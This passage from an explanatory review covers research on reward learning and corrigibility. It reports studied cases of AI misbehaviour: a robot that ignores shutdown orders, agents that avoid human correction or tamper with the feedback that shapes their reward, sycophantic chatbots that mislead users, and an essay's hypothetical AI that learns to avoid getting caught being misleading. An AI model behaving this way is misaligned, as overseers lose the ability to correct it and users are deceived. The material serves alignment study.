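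They also propose a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first few orders, ten in their simulations, and checks for each one whether any preferences it can represent would make that order the best choice. With the right features, such preferences should nearly always exist. If they often don't, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. This improved the results when features were missing and did no harm otherwise.

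The check can't detect every error. Carey describes a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. When the human repeatedly chooses the good one, her choices appear to match the robot's predictions perfectly, so it passes the check. It then starts acting independently and performs the bad action every time. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders forever.

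### When each side knows something different

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to cases in which neither side knows everything the other knows. In these cases, the best policy may involve the AI acting without permission, even with a perfectly rational human, no errors in the model and free communication of the final decision.

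In one example, a human wants an assistant to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version its code is for. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0.

| Operating system | Value of running old code | Value of running new code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

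If the assistant always asks, the human can't tell which code she is approving. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and approve on version 2.0, which is worth (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average. They do better if the assistant runs old code immediately and asks only about new code. She still approves only on version 2.0, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

Old code is fairly safe to run on either version, so asking her about it mainly risks an unnecessary refusal. The assistant bypasses her because her answer can't take account of information that only the assistant has, not because it is overconfident or working against her.

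The assistant could fix this by telling her which code it has. She could then approve only the two good combinations, for an average of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always wait for her decision. Garber and colleagues prove that this works in general if the assistant can communicate everything it has observed. But giving the human more information, giving the assistant less, or letting it send only a limited message can each make the best policy less deferential in some games.

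## Can a learner influence the feedback it learns from?

Alice's assistant could ask her, "Do you mind flying overnight?" or "You don't mind flying overnight, do you?" The second, leading question is more likely to make her say she doesn't mind, and a traveller who doesn't mind is easier to satisfy. If the assistant's score depends on whatever reward function it ends up with, it has a reason to ask the leading question.

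*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the term "feedback tampering" for cases where an agent influences how its own reward function is trained or updated. An agent can do this without wishing to deceive anyone if it finds, by planning or by trial and error, that some ways of collecting feedback lead to higher scores.

### A child asks for career advice

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study agents that learn a reward function while maximising it. Their main example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which to be. The parent's answer determines the child's reward function. The banker reward function is easier to satisfy, so the child will get a reward of 10 if it learns the banker function and 1 if it learns the doctor function.

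A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change, so learning just means finding out those facts. It is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change the reward function it expects to learn on average, and riggable if they can.

In symbols, let *h* be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations, and let ρ be the learning process, which gives each reward function R a probability P(R | *h*, ρ). Let ξ be the agent's prior over possible environments μ. The process is uninfluenceable if there is some rule η, which assigns probabilities to reward functions in each environment, such that for every *h*

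$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid\eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h,\xi)$$

The history matters here only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. The process is unriggable if, after any partial history *h*ₘ, the expected reward function

$$\sum_{h}P(h\mid h_m,\pi,\xi)\sum_R P(R\mid h,\rho)\,R$$

is the same for every policy π.

The child's rule can fit any of these descriptions, depending on what the child believes about its parents.

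| What the child believes | If it asks its mother | If it asks its father | The process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents would give the same answer, and either answer is equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | The same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Banker or doctor, 50% each | Unriggable but influenceable |
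| The mother would say banker and the father doctor | Banker | Doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and the child can learn it from either parent. If the child knows that they disagree, it chooses its own reward function by choosing which parent to ask.

In the middle case, the mother would say banker and the father doctor, but the child doesn't know this. If it asks its mother, it becomes certain that the banker reward function is right, and if it asks its father, it becomes certain of the doctor one. No rule η can give both results, since it would have to assign probability 1 to each reward function in the same environment. So the child's choice of parent affects the outcome, even though the child can't predict how.

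An agent can exploit even an unriggable process. In another of Armstrong and colleagues' examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with whichever colour it gets. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward functions assigned to heads and tails without swapping the colours. The chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half either way, so the process is unriggable. But after the swap, the agent is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

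### Accepting less of everything

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because an agent can't choose actions that it expects to make any environment seem more or less likely. Averaged over everything it might observe, its later probability for each environment equals its present one.

Armstrong and colleagues also prove a partial converse. For every unriggable process, there is an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward functions and therefore the same best policy, although it may need a larger set of possible environments. In the child's middle case, the uninfluenceable process assigns worlds where both parents say banker a reward function of 1.5 times the banker reward minus 0.5 times the doctor reward. It assigns worlds where the parents disagree half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward. If the mother says banker, these two kinds of world are equally likely,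 so their reward functions average to the banker reward.

The chess player would make the same swap under the equivalent process. The equivalence shows that the swap would be reasonable for an agent learning about a different and rather odd set of goals, but this doesn't justify the chess player's swap.

Riggable processes can lead a learner to waste reward. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 under both reward functions, and the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor".

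| | Banker reward | Doctor reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father earns 1 more reward than asking the mother, whichever reward function is right. But the child asks its mother, because it then ends up with the banker reward function and gets a reward of 9. If it asked its father, it would end up with the doctor reward function and get a reward of 1.

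The best policy for an unriggable process never accepts a certain loss like this under every candidate reward function. Some riggable processes also avoid such a loss. For example, without the extra penalty, the child would lose nothing by asking its mother. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that a process is riggable exactly when replacing its candidate reward functions, without changing its structure, can make the best policy accept such a loss.

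### Three ways to go wrong in a small grid

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a grid version of the example. The father is one square west of the agent and the mother two squares east. Money lies one square north and a stethoscope one square south. The money is worth 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and each move costs 0.1 under both. An agent that asks neither parent gives each reward function a probability of one half.

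The experimenters treat the mother's answer as correct. They compare the ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" agent, which pursues whatever goal the mother would name if it asked her.

| What the agent believes the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Value by its own reckoning | True reward | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
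| Both doctor | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the agent already knows what its mother would say. But its reward function changes only when it hears the answer, so it makes five moves instead of one.

In the second row, the agent knows that either parent would tell it to become a doctor, and it would then get at most 0.7 after the shortest detour. If it avoids both parents, it can count half of the 10 for the money, or 5. This agent avoids the question because the answer would change its goal, unlike learners that stop asking because they are confident and expect the answer to change nothing.

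In the third row, the agent asks its father because he is closer. When the parents agree, it earns 9.7 or 0.7. When they disagree, it fetches the wrong object and gets −0.3. It averages 2.45 over the four combinations. This loss depends on treating the mother as the authority, but a designer may have a reason to trust one source over another, and the agent has no incentive to respect that preference. When the agents believe that the parents agree, both ask the father and earn 5.2 on average.

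The agents learned these policies through Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method, so the behaviour doesn't require sophisticated scheming. But the experimenters built the loophole into the task by letting a single answer settle everything, so the results don't show how often such loopholes occur in practice.

### What would she have said otherwise?

The counterfactual agent illustrates a general way to make a learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose someone tells an agent to maximise the reward function written in an envelope an hour ago. The process is uninfluenceable because the agent can't change the past. If the instruction instead refers to what the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can influence the process by writing the contents itself. If it refers to what the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable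 again. The agent can still write a note, but the note isn't evidence of what someone else would have written.

To apply this to any learning process, the designer chooses a default policy π. The probability of each reward function in an environment is then whatever the original process would have given if the agent had followed the default there:

$$P(R\mid\eta_\pi,\mu)=\sum_h P(h\mid\pi,\mu)\,P(R\mid h,\rho)$$

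The result depends on the default. In the grid, the default was to walk to the mother. If it had been to walk to the father, his answer would have been the correct one. The agent also has to predict what would have happened under the default. If the default is that nobody switched the agent on, nobody ever observes what would have happened, so a mistaken prediction could last indefinitely.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* compares other designs, using a robot that should gather diamonds but starts with a reward function that favours rocks. A user corrects the reward function if the robot visits her, and the robot can also change it by standing on certain squares. A robot that maximises the reward it will receive changes the function so that both rocks and diamonds are rewarded, and collects both. Another robot judges plans by its current reward function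 and foresees that a correction would change its later behaviour. It therefore avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks, which locks in the wrong reward function.

A third robot also judges plans by its current reward function but ignores how future corrections would affect its behaviour. It neither avoids the user nor tampers with the squares, and it ends up gathering diamonds. But its indifference also leaves it with no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

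Armstrong and colleagues concede that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. The agent's behaviour affects whether people step in and what they change. To avoid this, designers would have to work out the process rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". But if nobody can alter the process once it is running, the designers lose the easiest way to fix any mistakes in it. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are almost unriggable but easier to specify and modify.

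It is also unclear which influences are bad. If the assistant books Alice an overnight flight and she enjoys it, her new preference may be as genuine as the old one, yet a counterfactual assistant would keep acting on the old one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) models such changes with a Markov decision process in which the AI's actions can change the person's reward function, so the same flight can be worth −3 to Alice before the change and +1 after it. The paper shows that existing alignment methods may reward questionable influence in such settings.

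### When people learn from the learner

A system can also affect its feedback without gaining anything from it. People who use a chatbot may pick up some of its views, and developers may then train the next version on what those people say.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose that this loop could make a whole population settle on false beliefs, a state they call "lock-in". In their model, people try to estimate an unknown quantity. In each round, everyone makes a noisy measurement, tells the AI what they believe and how sure they are, and reads the AI's summary of everybody's beliefs. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes their own views. The AI likewise treats their reports as independent of what it told them.

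Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's report, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's summary. With N − 1 people and one AI, each round trip multiplies the evidence in circulation by

$$r=(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If *r* is at most 1, everyone's belief converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the probability of converging to the truth is zero. (As printed, the theorem refers to each person's private estimate, but that always converges, so it must mean the belief that combines the estimate with the AI's summary.)

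Double counting explains this, because a piece of evidence counts once at first, *r* more times after one round trip, *r*² more times after the next, and so on. With *r* at 0.9, evidence from the start counts about 10 times after 50 round trips, and evidence from ten round trips ago counts about 7 times, so people are too confident but weigh old and new evidence fairly evenly. With *r* at 1.1, those counts are about 1,280 and 18. The first few measurements then dominate, so their random errors become permanent, and more feedback makes people more confident without making them more accurate.

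Qiu and colleagues consider the condition weak, because with 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to meet it. But this depends on how the AI combines reports. If it gave each of the 100 people a weight of 1/100, so that its stated certainty matched the average person's, *r* would equal λ₂. The population would then go wrong only if people gave the AI's summary more weight than its stated certainty warrants. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to trust each report less as the group grows, and that fact-checking and sources of AI knowledge other than people counteract the loop.

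Learners could also track where a report came from. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) trained language models to do this and placed them in a simulated loop where people repeated the AI's reports without adding evidence. On average, the training reduced several measures of error by 65–77% for one family of models and by 79–91% for another.

A feedback loop can also mislead a single person. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) considers a user who tells a chatbot her hypothesis and receives examples the chatbot chose to fit it. If she treats them as a fair sample and updates by Bayes' rule, she becomes more confident but gets no closer to the truth. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) finds in a similar model that the user can still be misled even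 if the chatbot never invents facts and she knows it may be flattering her.

### Simulated people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with 100 agents played by GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model. The same model played an "authority" that read all the agents' opinions and broadcast a summary. The agents regarded the authority as an expert and revised their opinions after the broadcast. The opinions came from a Reddit forum and covered four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. On all four, diversity fell and the agents converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

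This supports the idea that such a loop reduces diversity, but not necessarily the proposed mechanism. On one topic, the agents' average rose from about 0.5 to about 0.9. Double counting alone wouldn't move a balanced group that far, so the language model's biases probably contributed. The agents also received no new evidence that could have corrected them.

Language models may also be poor stand-ins for people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people who read Reddit comments and revised their opinions. None of the models reproduced people's initial opinions, or revised the opinions it had generated the way people revised theirs. This criticism applies less directly to Qiu and colleagues, who took their starting opinions from real posts.

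### What chat logs can show

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a year of conversations between about 167,000 people and versions of ChatGPT. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree of related ideas, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

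Over time, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. The stronger evidence comes from the dates when a new version replaced an old one. If the loop operates, diversity should start to fall faster at those dates, while most other influences should change smoothly. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three dates, though one of these results was less consistent on other measures. An analysis of heavy users that controlled for each user's identity found a negative effect on all six measures, but the effect was statistically significant on only two, and not on the main one (*p* = 0.07).

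Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why the drops occur. A new version may differ from the old one in many ways, and people may use it for different tasks. We can't tell from the logs whether the new version had absorbed its users' views, which would complete the feedback loop. The diversity of concepts also doesn't measure agreement, since two people on opposite sides of a debate about abortion mention many of the same concepts.

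Later work gives more reason for caution. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, studied about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that individuals changed their habits very little, while population-wide trends came mostly from new users who differed from earlier ones. They also found that WildChat contains an unusually large share of expert users. They studied tasks and writing style, not values, so their results don't contradict the lock-in hypothesis, but they show how a population can appear to change when its members barely do. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, found that WildChat users settled into habitual phrasing within a few sessions, then started exploring again when they switched from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This renewed exploration was in how people worded requests, so it could happen even if the range of topics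 they discussed narrowed.

Experiments can test the AI's influence on people more directly. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything. Others read a fixed AI-written text instead. Those who talked with an AI then gave personal interests more priority relative to social ones, by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale. The difference almost vanished by the next task, and the participants' values did not detectably become more alike.

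Even a temporary shift in a person's priorities could affect a value learner, because a rating given right after a conversation would reflect the shifted priorities. Results from other experiments are mixed. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites work in which interaction with AI amplified people's small initial biases, but also a story-writing experiment in which mixed groups of people and AI systems balanced creativity and diversity better than groups of AI systems alone.

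Rahman and colleagues didn't retrain a model on their participants' answers, so their experiment tests only half of the loop. Qiu and colleagues propose randomised trials to get better causal evidence. AI companies could run these trials on their own chatbots, and outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies.

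## How much do continued feedback and well-chosen questions repair?

A learner that tracks its uncertainty can ask questions to reduce it. Mindermann and colleagues proposed active inverse reward design, in which the assistant offers Alice a small set of proxy rewards, called a query, and she picks the one that leads to the best flight. The assistant then updates its beliefs with the same formula as in ordinary inverse reward design, but the update takes less computation because the normalising constant sums over only the proxies in the query instead of every proxy she could have written.

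The three training flights show why a small set helps. Flight A is direct and costs $100, B has a stop and costs $97, and C has a stop, flies overnight and costs $96. Suppose the assistant has already learned that Alice would pay $5 to avoid a stop, and gives even odds that she would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight. It offers her two proxies that both ignore stops. One counts only the fare and leads to C. The other adds a $3 penalty for flying overnight and leads to B.

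Both proxies are bad because neither leads to A. But B is better than C by 2 if Alice minds flying overnight, and C is better than B by 1 if she doesn't. With β at 1, she picks the proxy that leads to B 88% of the time if she minds and 27% of the time if she doesn't. So if she picks that proxy, the odds that she minds rise to about 3.3 to 1.

### Measuring what a question is likely to reveal

The assistant chooses the query with the highest expected information gain:

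$$\text{gain}=H(\text{answer})-\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(\text{answer}\mid r)\big]$$

Here *H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. The first term is how unpredictable Alice's answer is, given what the assistant believes. The second is how unpredictable her answer would be, averaged over the posterior, if the assistant knew her reward function *r*. Subtracting the second term gives no credit to questions whose answers are unpredictable only because Alice chooses randomly. If she had to choose between two identical flights, both terms would be 1 bit and the gain would be 0.

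For the overnight question, the gains in bits are:

| Flights the proxies on offer lead to | If Alice sometimes errs (β = 1) | If she never errs |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.11 | 0 |
| A, B or C | 0.10 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.30 | 1 |

Adding the best flight, A, to the last query removes two thirds of its value, because Alice usually picks A whether or not she minds flying overnight. Letting her choose from all possible proxies has the same weakness. If she never errs, choosing the best of ten proxies has only ten possible outcomes, while comparing them in pairs can reveal her full ranking, which is one of about 3.6 million.

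Finding the best query is hard because there are about 75 million ways to choose 5 proxies from a pool of 100. Mindermann and colleagues start with a random proxy and repeatedly add whichever one increases the gain most, which takes at most about 500 evaluations. In their tests, this worked as well as searching 10,000 random queries. They also tried asking the designer to set one or a few weights while the system fixed the others at informative values.

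In the tests, each simulated designer answered 20 queries, and the experimenters measured regret in 100 new environments. In one task the learner chose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and in the other it crossed a grid containing 20 objects to approach or avoid. On the first query, offering every proxy worked best. After as few as five queries, small queries gave lower regret than offering every proxy, even when the experimenters picked them at random. Choosing queries by information gain did much better than choosing at random, especially in later rounds, when a random query was unlikely to address the little that remained uncertain.

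The conditions of these tests favoured the method, because the simulated designers made exactly the kind of mistakes the learner assumed, at the same rate, and were no less accurate when the list of proxies was longer. Mindermann and colleagues left tests with real designers for later.

### Confident beliefs and missing lava

Information gain measures how much the learner expects to reduce its own uncertainty, which can happen without the learner getting closer to the truth. When Mindermann and colleagues' learner wrongly assumed a linear reward, it became confident while its regret stayed high. Anyone monitoring only its confidence would have thought the questions were working.

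A learner whose hypothesis space included quadratic rewards did well with the same kind of question, so the hypothesis space was the part that needed fixing. The designer still chose among linear proxies, but the learner drew its inferences from the behaviour each proxy produced, so the proxies didn't have to be as complicated as the true reward.

The other failure involves features missing from the training environment. If a robot's map has no lava, two proxies that differ only in their lava penalty lead to the same route. Every query about lava on that map then has a gain of zero, so choosing queries more carefully can't help, and the robot needs a different map.

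### Learning across many tasks

In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) study a learner that faces a series of tasks. The human's general values, such as courtesy towards other drivers, stay the same across tasks, and each task adds its own known reward, such as one for parking the car.

If the learner can choose the tasks, it can find the human's values by binary search. Suppose a state has an unknown reward between −1 and 1, and the human can either stay there or move to a state worth 0. If she leaves, the reward is below 0. The learner then adds a bonus of 0.5 for staying, and if she now stays, the reward is above −0.5. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards. One demonstration can do this for every state at once, so seven are enough to find all the rewards to within 0.01, regardless of the number of states.

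The search relies on the human never making a mistake. If the true reward is −0.3 but she stays by mistake in the first task, the learner discards every value below 0. Her later choices, all correct, push the estimate down towards 0 but never below it, so the learner ends up certain of a wrong value. A Bayesian learner that allowed for mistakes would need more demonstrations but could recover.

Usually a learner can't choose its tasks. Amin and colleagues therefore consider tasks that arrive in any order, even one designed to cause trouble. The learner proposes a policy for each task, and if it is worse than the best policy by more than ε, this counts as a mistake and the human demonstrates what she would have done. With *d* unknown reward parameters, each between −1 and 1, the number of mistakes is at most

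$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

For ten parameters and an ε of 0.1, this bound is about 1,065 mistakes. The learner encloses the remaining candidates in an ellipsoid, the many-dimensional version of an oval, and acts on the reward function at its centre. A correction shows which half of the ellipsoid contains the true reward function, and the learner encloses that half in a smaller ellipsoid. Each cut shrinks the volume by at least a known factor, but no cut can remove a small region near the true reward function, so the number of cuts is limited. In the worst case, any algorithm must make at least on the order of *d* log(1/ε) mistakes.

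This is a strong result because it holds for any number of tasks and doesn't require the learner to identify the reward. If every task is the same, the learner can copy the first demonstration forever. It never learns the human's other values, but this doesn't hurt its performance.

However, the bound limits the number of mistakes but not when they happen. The last one could follow a million flawless tasks, by which time people may have stopped checking. The human also has to notice each mistake. Amin and colleagues suggest that a flaw she doesn't notice shouldn't count as a mistake. That seems reasonable for parking, but less so for a decision whose harm shows up years later.

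When she gives a correction, they have her take over from the state where the learner went wrong. If she started the task again from the beginning, she might never reach that state, because she acts better than the learner does.

### Looking for environments where the reward fails

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan have the robot propose environments to its designer. The robot keeps a posterior over reward functions, estimates how much it would learn from a proxy reward designed for each candidate environment, and proposes the most informative one. The designer then either revises her proxy to work there as well or writes a separate proxy for that environment alone.

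In the flight example, the assistant might propose a market with D, a direct daytime flight for $100, and E, a direct overnight flight for $98. In that market, a choice between a proxy that leads to D and one that leads to E has a gain of 0.30 bits, the same as the choice between B and C. It also shows Alice the mistake her proxy would have caused.

He and Dragan found this pattern in simulations of a car merging into the left lane. The method tended to propose environments where the current best guess about the reward failed, although it doesn't look for failures directly. Its proposals led to lower regret than random or crowded environments did. Some useful environments looked easy, such as a road with only two other vehicles, where the car crashed.

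They then asked 14 robotics experts to design rewards over four rounds. There was no true reward to compare with, so they counted violations of seven criteria, such as collisions and leaving the road. The experts' rewards led to the fewest violations when the method had chosen the environments. An automated search for violations would have missed several of the environments that the experts rated as the clearest failures, because they involved no violations. In some of these, the car narrowly avoided a collision.

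This could address the missing lava, but only if the simulator's set of possible environments includes lava. He and Dragan acknowledge that realistic sets are hard to obtain and that there is no formal guarantee that their method will find the failures. Their test was also small, with a reward function of only six features.

### Revising a goal that is never complete

All these methods try to learn the true reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens if the stated goal always leaves something out. In its model, a person wants more of several attributes of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot steadily increases the value of a proxy that depends on only some of those attributes.

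Their example is a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the squares of these four attributes can add up to at most 100. True utility is the sum of all four, but the proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality. The table adds an invented starting point and assumes that no attribute can fall below 0.

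| Stage | Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy is a good guide at first, because revenue and quality start out neglected. It later becomes misleading, and the last 0.1 gain in proxy utility reduces true utility by nearly 2.

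Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot's optimisation settles at some state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value there. They also work out when optimising any incomplete proxy eventually makes true utility arbitrarily low. The omitted attributes must be able to fall far enough, and for any level of utility, the achievable states with at least that much utility must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the second condition means that gains in some attributes can't keep making up for unlimited losses in others.

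Regular updates can prevent this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, at least in theory, a person gains utility by changing the proxy at regular intervals to suit the current allocation of resources. In the example, the designers could switch the proxy to diversity and well-being once revenue and quality reach 6, and switch back when diversity and well-being reach 6. Although the proxy would always be incomplete and the designers would have to keep revising it, true utility would stay between 19.5 and 20, close to the best possible.

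The designers have to update each proxy before the robot finishes optimising it. If they waited, the system would swing between two extremes, each worth 14.1. They also have to know when an omitted attribute is getting scarce, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe one such attribute, community well-being, as extremely hard to measure.

### Fresh comparisons for language models

RLHF developers face a similar choice between collecting comparisons once (the offline setting) and collecting more as the chatbot changes (the online setting). *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarises guarantees for a method that works in both settings, assuming rewards are linear in known features. In the online setting, total regret after *T* rounds grows roughly as √*T*, so average regret shrinks as 1/√*T*. In the offline setting, the shortfall shrinks at the same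 kind of rate, 1/√*N* for *N* comparisons, but only if the data have sufficient coverage, and collecting more comparisons from the same source doesn't remove that condition.

An offline learner should be pessimistic about rare options because it can't test them, but an online learner can try them and get feedback. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) reverses the sign of the term for this pessimism in its online method, which encourages the model to try unfamiliar outputs.

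The pessimistic assistant avoided self-transfers, which are worth −40 to Alice, after a single misleading rating of 10. Suppose it instead adds its margin (30 divided by the square root of the number of ratings) to the average rating. It then books a self-transfer and gets a rating of −40. The average is now −15 and the margin 21, so self-transfers still score higher than a direct daytime flight, and the assistant books another. The score then drops to about −6 and it stops. Alice has lost 80, but the assistant has corrected its mistake, and it would also have found out if self-transfers had been the best option.

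Some of the theory calls training "online" if the chatbot generates new responses, even if no person judges them. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes a theorem by Song and colleagues about direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO needs data that cover all the responses the chatbot might give, whereas reinforcement learning needs only partial coverage, because the chatbot generates new responses during training and can discover good ones that the data lack. But a reward model may score those responses without any person seeing them, so the chatbot can discover responses that the reward model overrates just as easily as good ones.

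How developers collect the first batch of data can also affect what they learn later. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that developers can compute, before training, a sampling rule for the first batch that gives nearly the best possible coverage in every later round. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives guarantees for learners that act on their best estimate and so avoid the heavy computation that pessimism often requires.

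### Four rounds of RLHF

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) report the most direct test of repeated feedback in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. They ran four rounds of RLHF on a small language model with 410 million parameters. In each round, they trained a new reward model on fresh comparisons of the language model's answers to 1,000 instructions. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human labeller, so they could measure the "true" reward exactly.

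In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the model's KL divergence from its starting point passed about 200 nats, and eventually turned negative. Wolf and colleagues tested different ways of reusing old comparisons while restarting the language model each round, and with all of them the true reward stayed positive even that far out by the fourth round. The learned reward also tracked the true one more closely with each round. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

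The results depended on what the experimenters carried over from one round to the next:

| Choice | What worked best | What worked less well |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Training on those from every round | Using only the latest ones, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds |
| Reward models | Training one new model on all the comparisons | Averaging the models from earlier rounds, though a larger model narrowed the gap |
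| Language model | Restarting from the original model each round | Continuing from the last round's model |

When Wolf and colleagues started each round from the previous round's model, the model over-optimised again in the second round, and its average true reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds despite new comparisons. Prolonged optimisation had reduced the variety of its outputs. Starting each round from a blend of earlier models helped on average but didn't fix the worst cases. Better feedback can thus fail to repair a system's behaviour if training starts from a bad enough model. Restarting avoids this but discards what the model gained in earlier rounds.

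The models were small, and the labeller always applied the same standard. Real people tire, disagree and share biases. Extra rounds would bring a reward model closer to their judgements, including the mistaken ones.

Wolf and colleagues also explain why repeated RLHF might never settle. A reward model is stable if optimising a chatbot against it and then retraining on the results gives the same reward model back. One theorem guarantees convergence to a stable model, but only if the chatbot's outputs change gradually as the reward model changes. The guarantee generally doesn't apply, because a small change in a reward model can greatly change the outputs of a chatbot optimised against it. Even a stable reward model fits only the outputs that the chatbot currently produces, and may be wrong about better ones it never produces.

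### Can longer training make things worse?

The more closely a learner fits flawed feedback, the more closely it fits the flaws. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, an online essay, argues this about a hypothetical AI whose design resembles the brain's. One part learns how the world works, and another adjusts the AI's desires to match a reward function. The longer the second part runs, the better the desires match the reward function, including its errors. If the reward depends on people giving positive feedback, the AI may start wanting to force them to give it.

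An obvious response is to stop adjusting the desires at some point. Ordinary RLHF offers some support for stopping early, though there developers stop optimising against the reward model. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, with a fixed reward model, the true reward often rises at first and then falls. Developers can't see the true reward, so it is hard for them to know when to stop, but new human comparisons between earlier and later versions would give them some indication.

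The essay argues that plain early stopping is too crude for the AI it describes. Early stopping works against ordinary overfitting because a learner tends to pick up the simple, real pattern before the noise. But the goal people want may not be the simpler one. "Don't be misleading" isn't obviously simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", and the essay predicts that a system will learn the second first, because people react only to the misleading behavior they catch. Stopping early would then preserve the wrong goal.

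Because Alice chose in haste and the booking site always listed flight B first, her assistant was almost certain of the wrong preference after 50 choices. After ten typical choices, the odds in favor of that wrong preference would have been only about 5 to 1. An assistant that stopped there would have far more reason to ask her, and a few choices with the order reversed could still reverse its conclusion.

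The essay therefore favours stopping some updates and allowing others. It suggests that people do something similar, learning compassion from others who are present but not unlearning it when those people are out of sight and can't object. It also acknowledges that stopping has drawbacks. The desires a system has when they stop changing may depend on the order of its experiences, or even on chance. And a fuzzy concept such as "human flourishing" may extend in strange ways to situations the system has never met, with no further feedback to correct it. One reader replied that models such as Claude already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar cases. The essay offers no solution and no experiments, so it is better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how to balance it.

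### When does a further question help?

Another question helps only if the learner's remaining hypotheses predict different answers to it and at least one of those hypotheses is close to the true reward. The learner also needs a roughly correct model of how people answer. Gaikwad's calibration oracle was meant to supply part of that model by flagging situations where answers are unreliable.

A truthful and informative answer may be useless if it doesn't change what the learner does. Suppose Alice's assistant thinks she is equally likely to prefer an aisle or a window seat, and the wrong one costs her 10 cents. It also thinks there is a 5% chance that the self-transfer it is about to book would cost her $40 more than the next best flight. If she answers without error, asking about the seat yields 1 bit and saves 5 cents per trip on average, while asking about the self-transfer yields only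 0.29 bits but saves $2.

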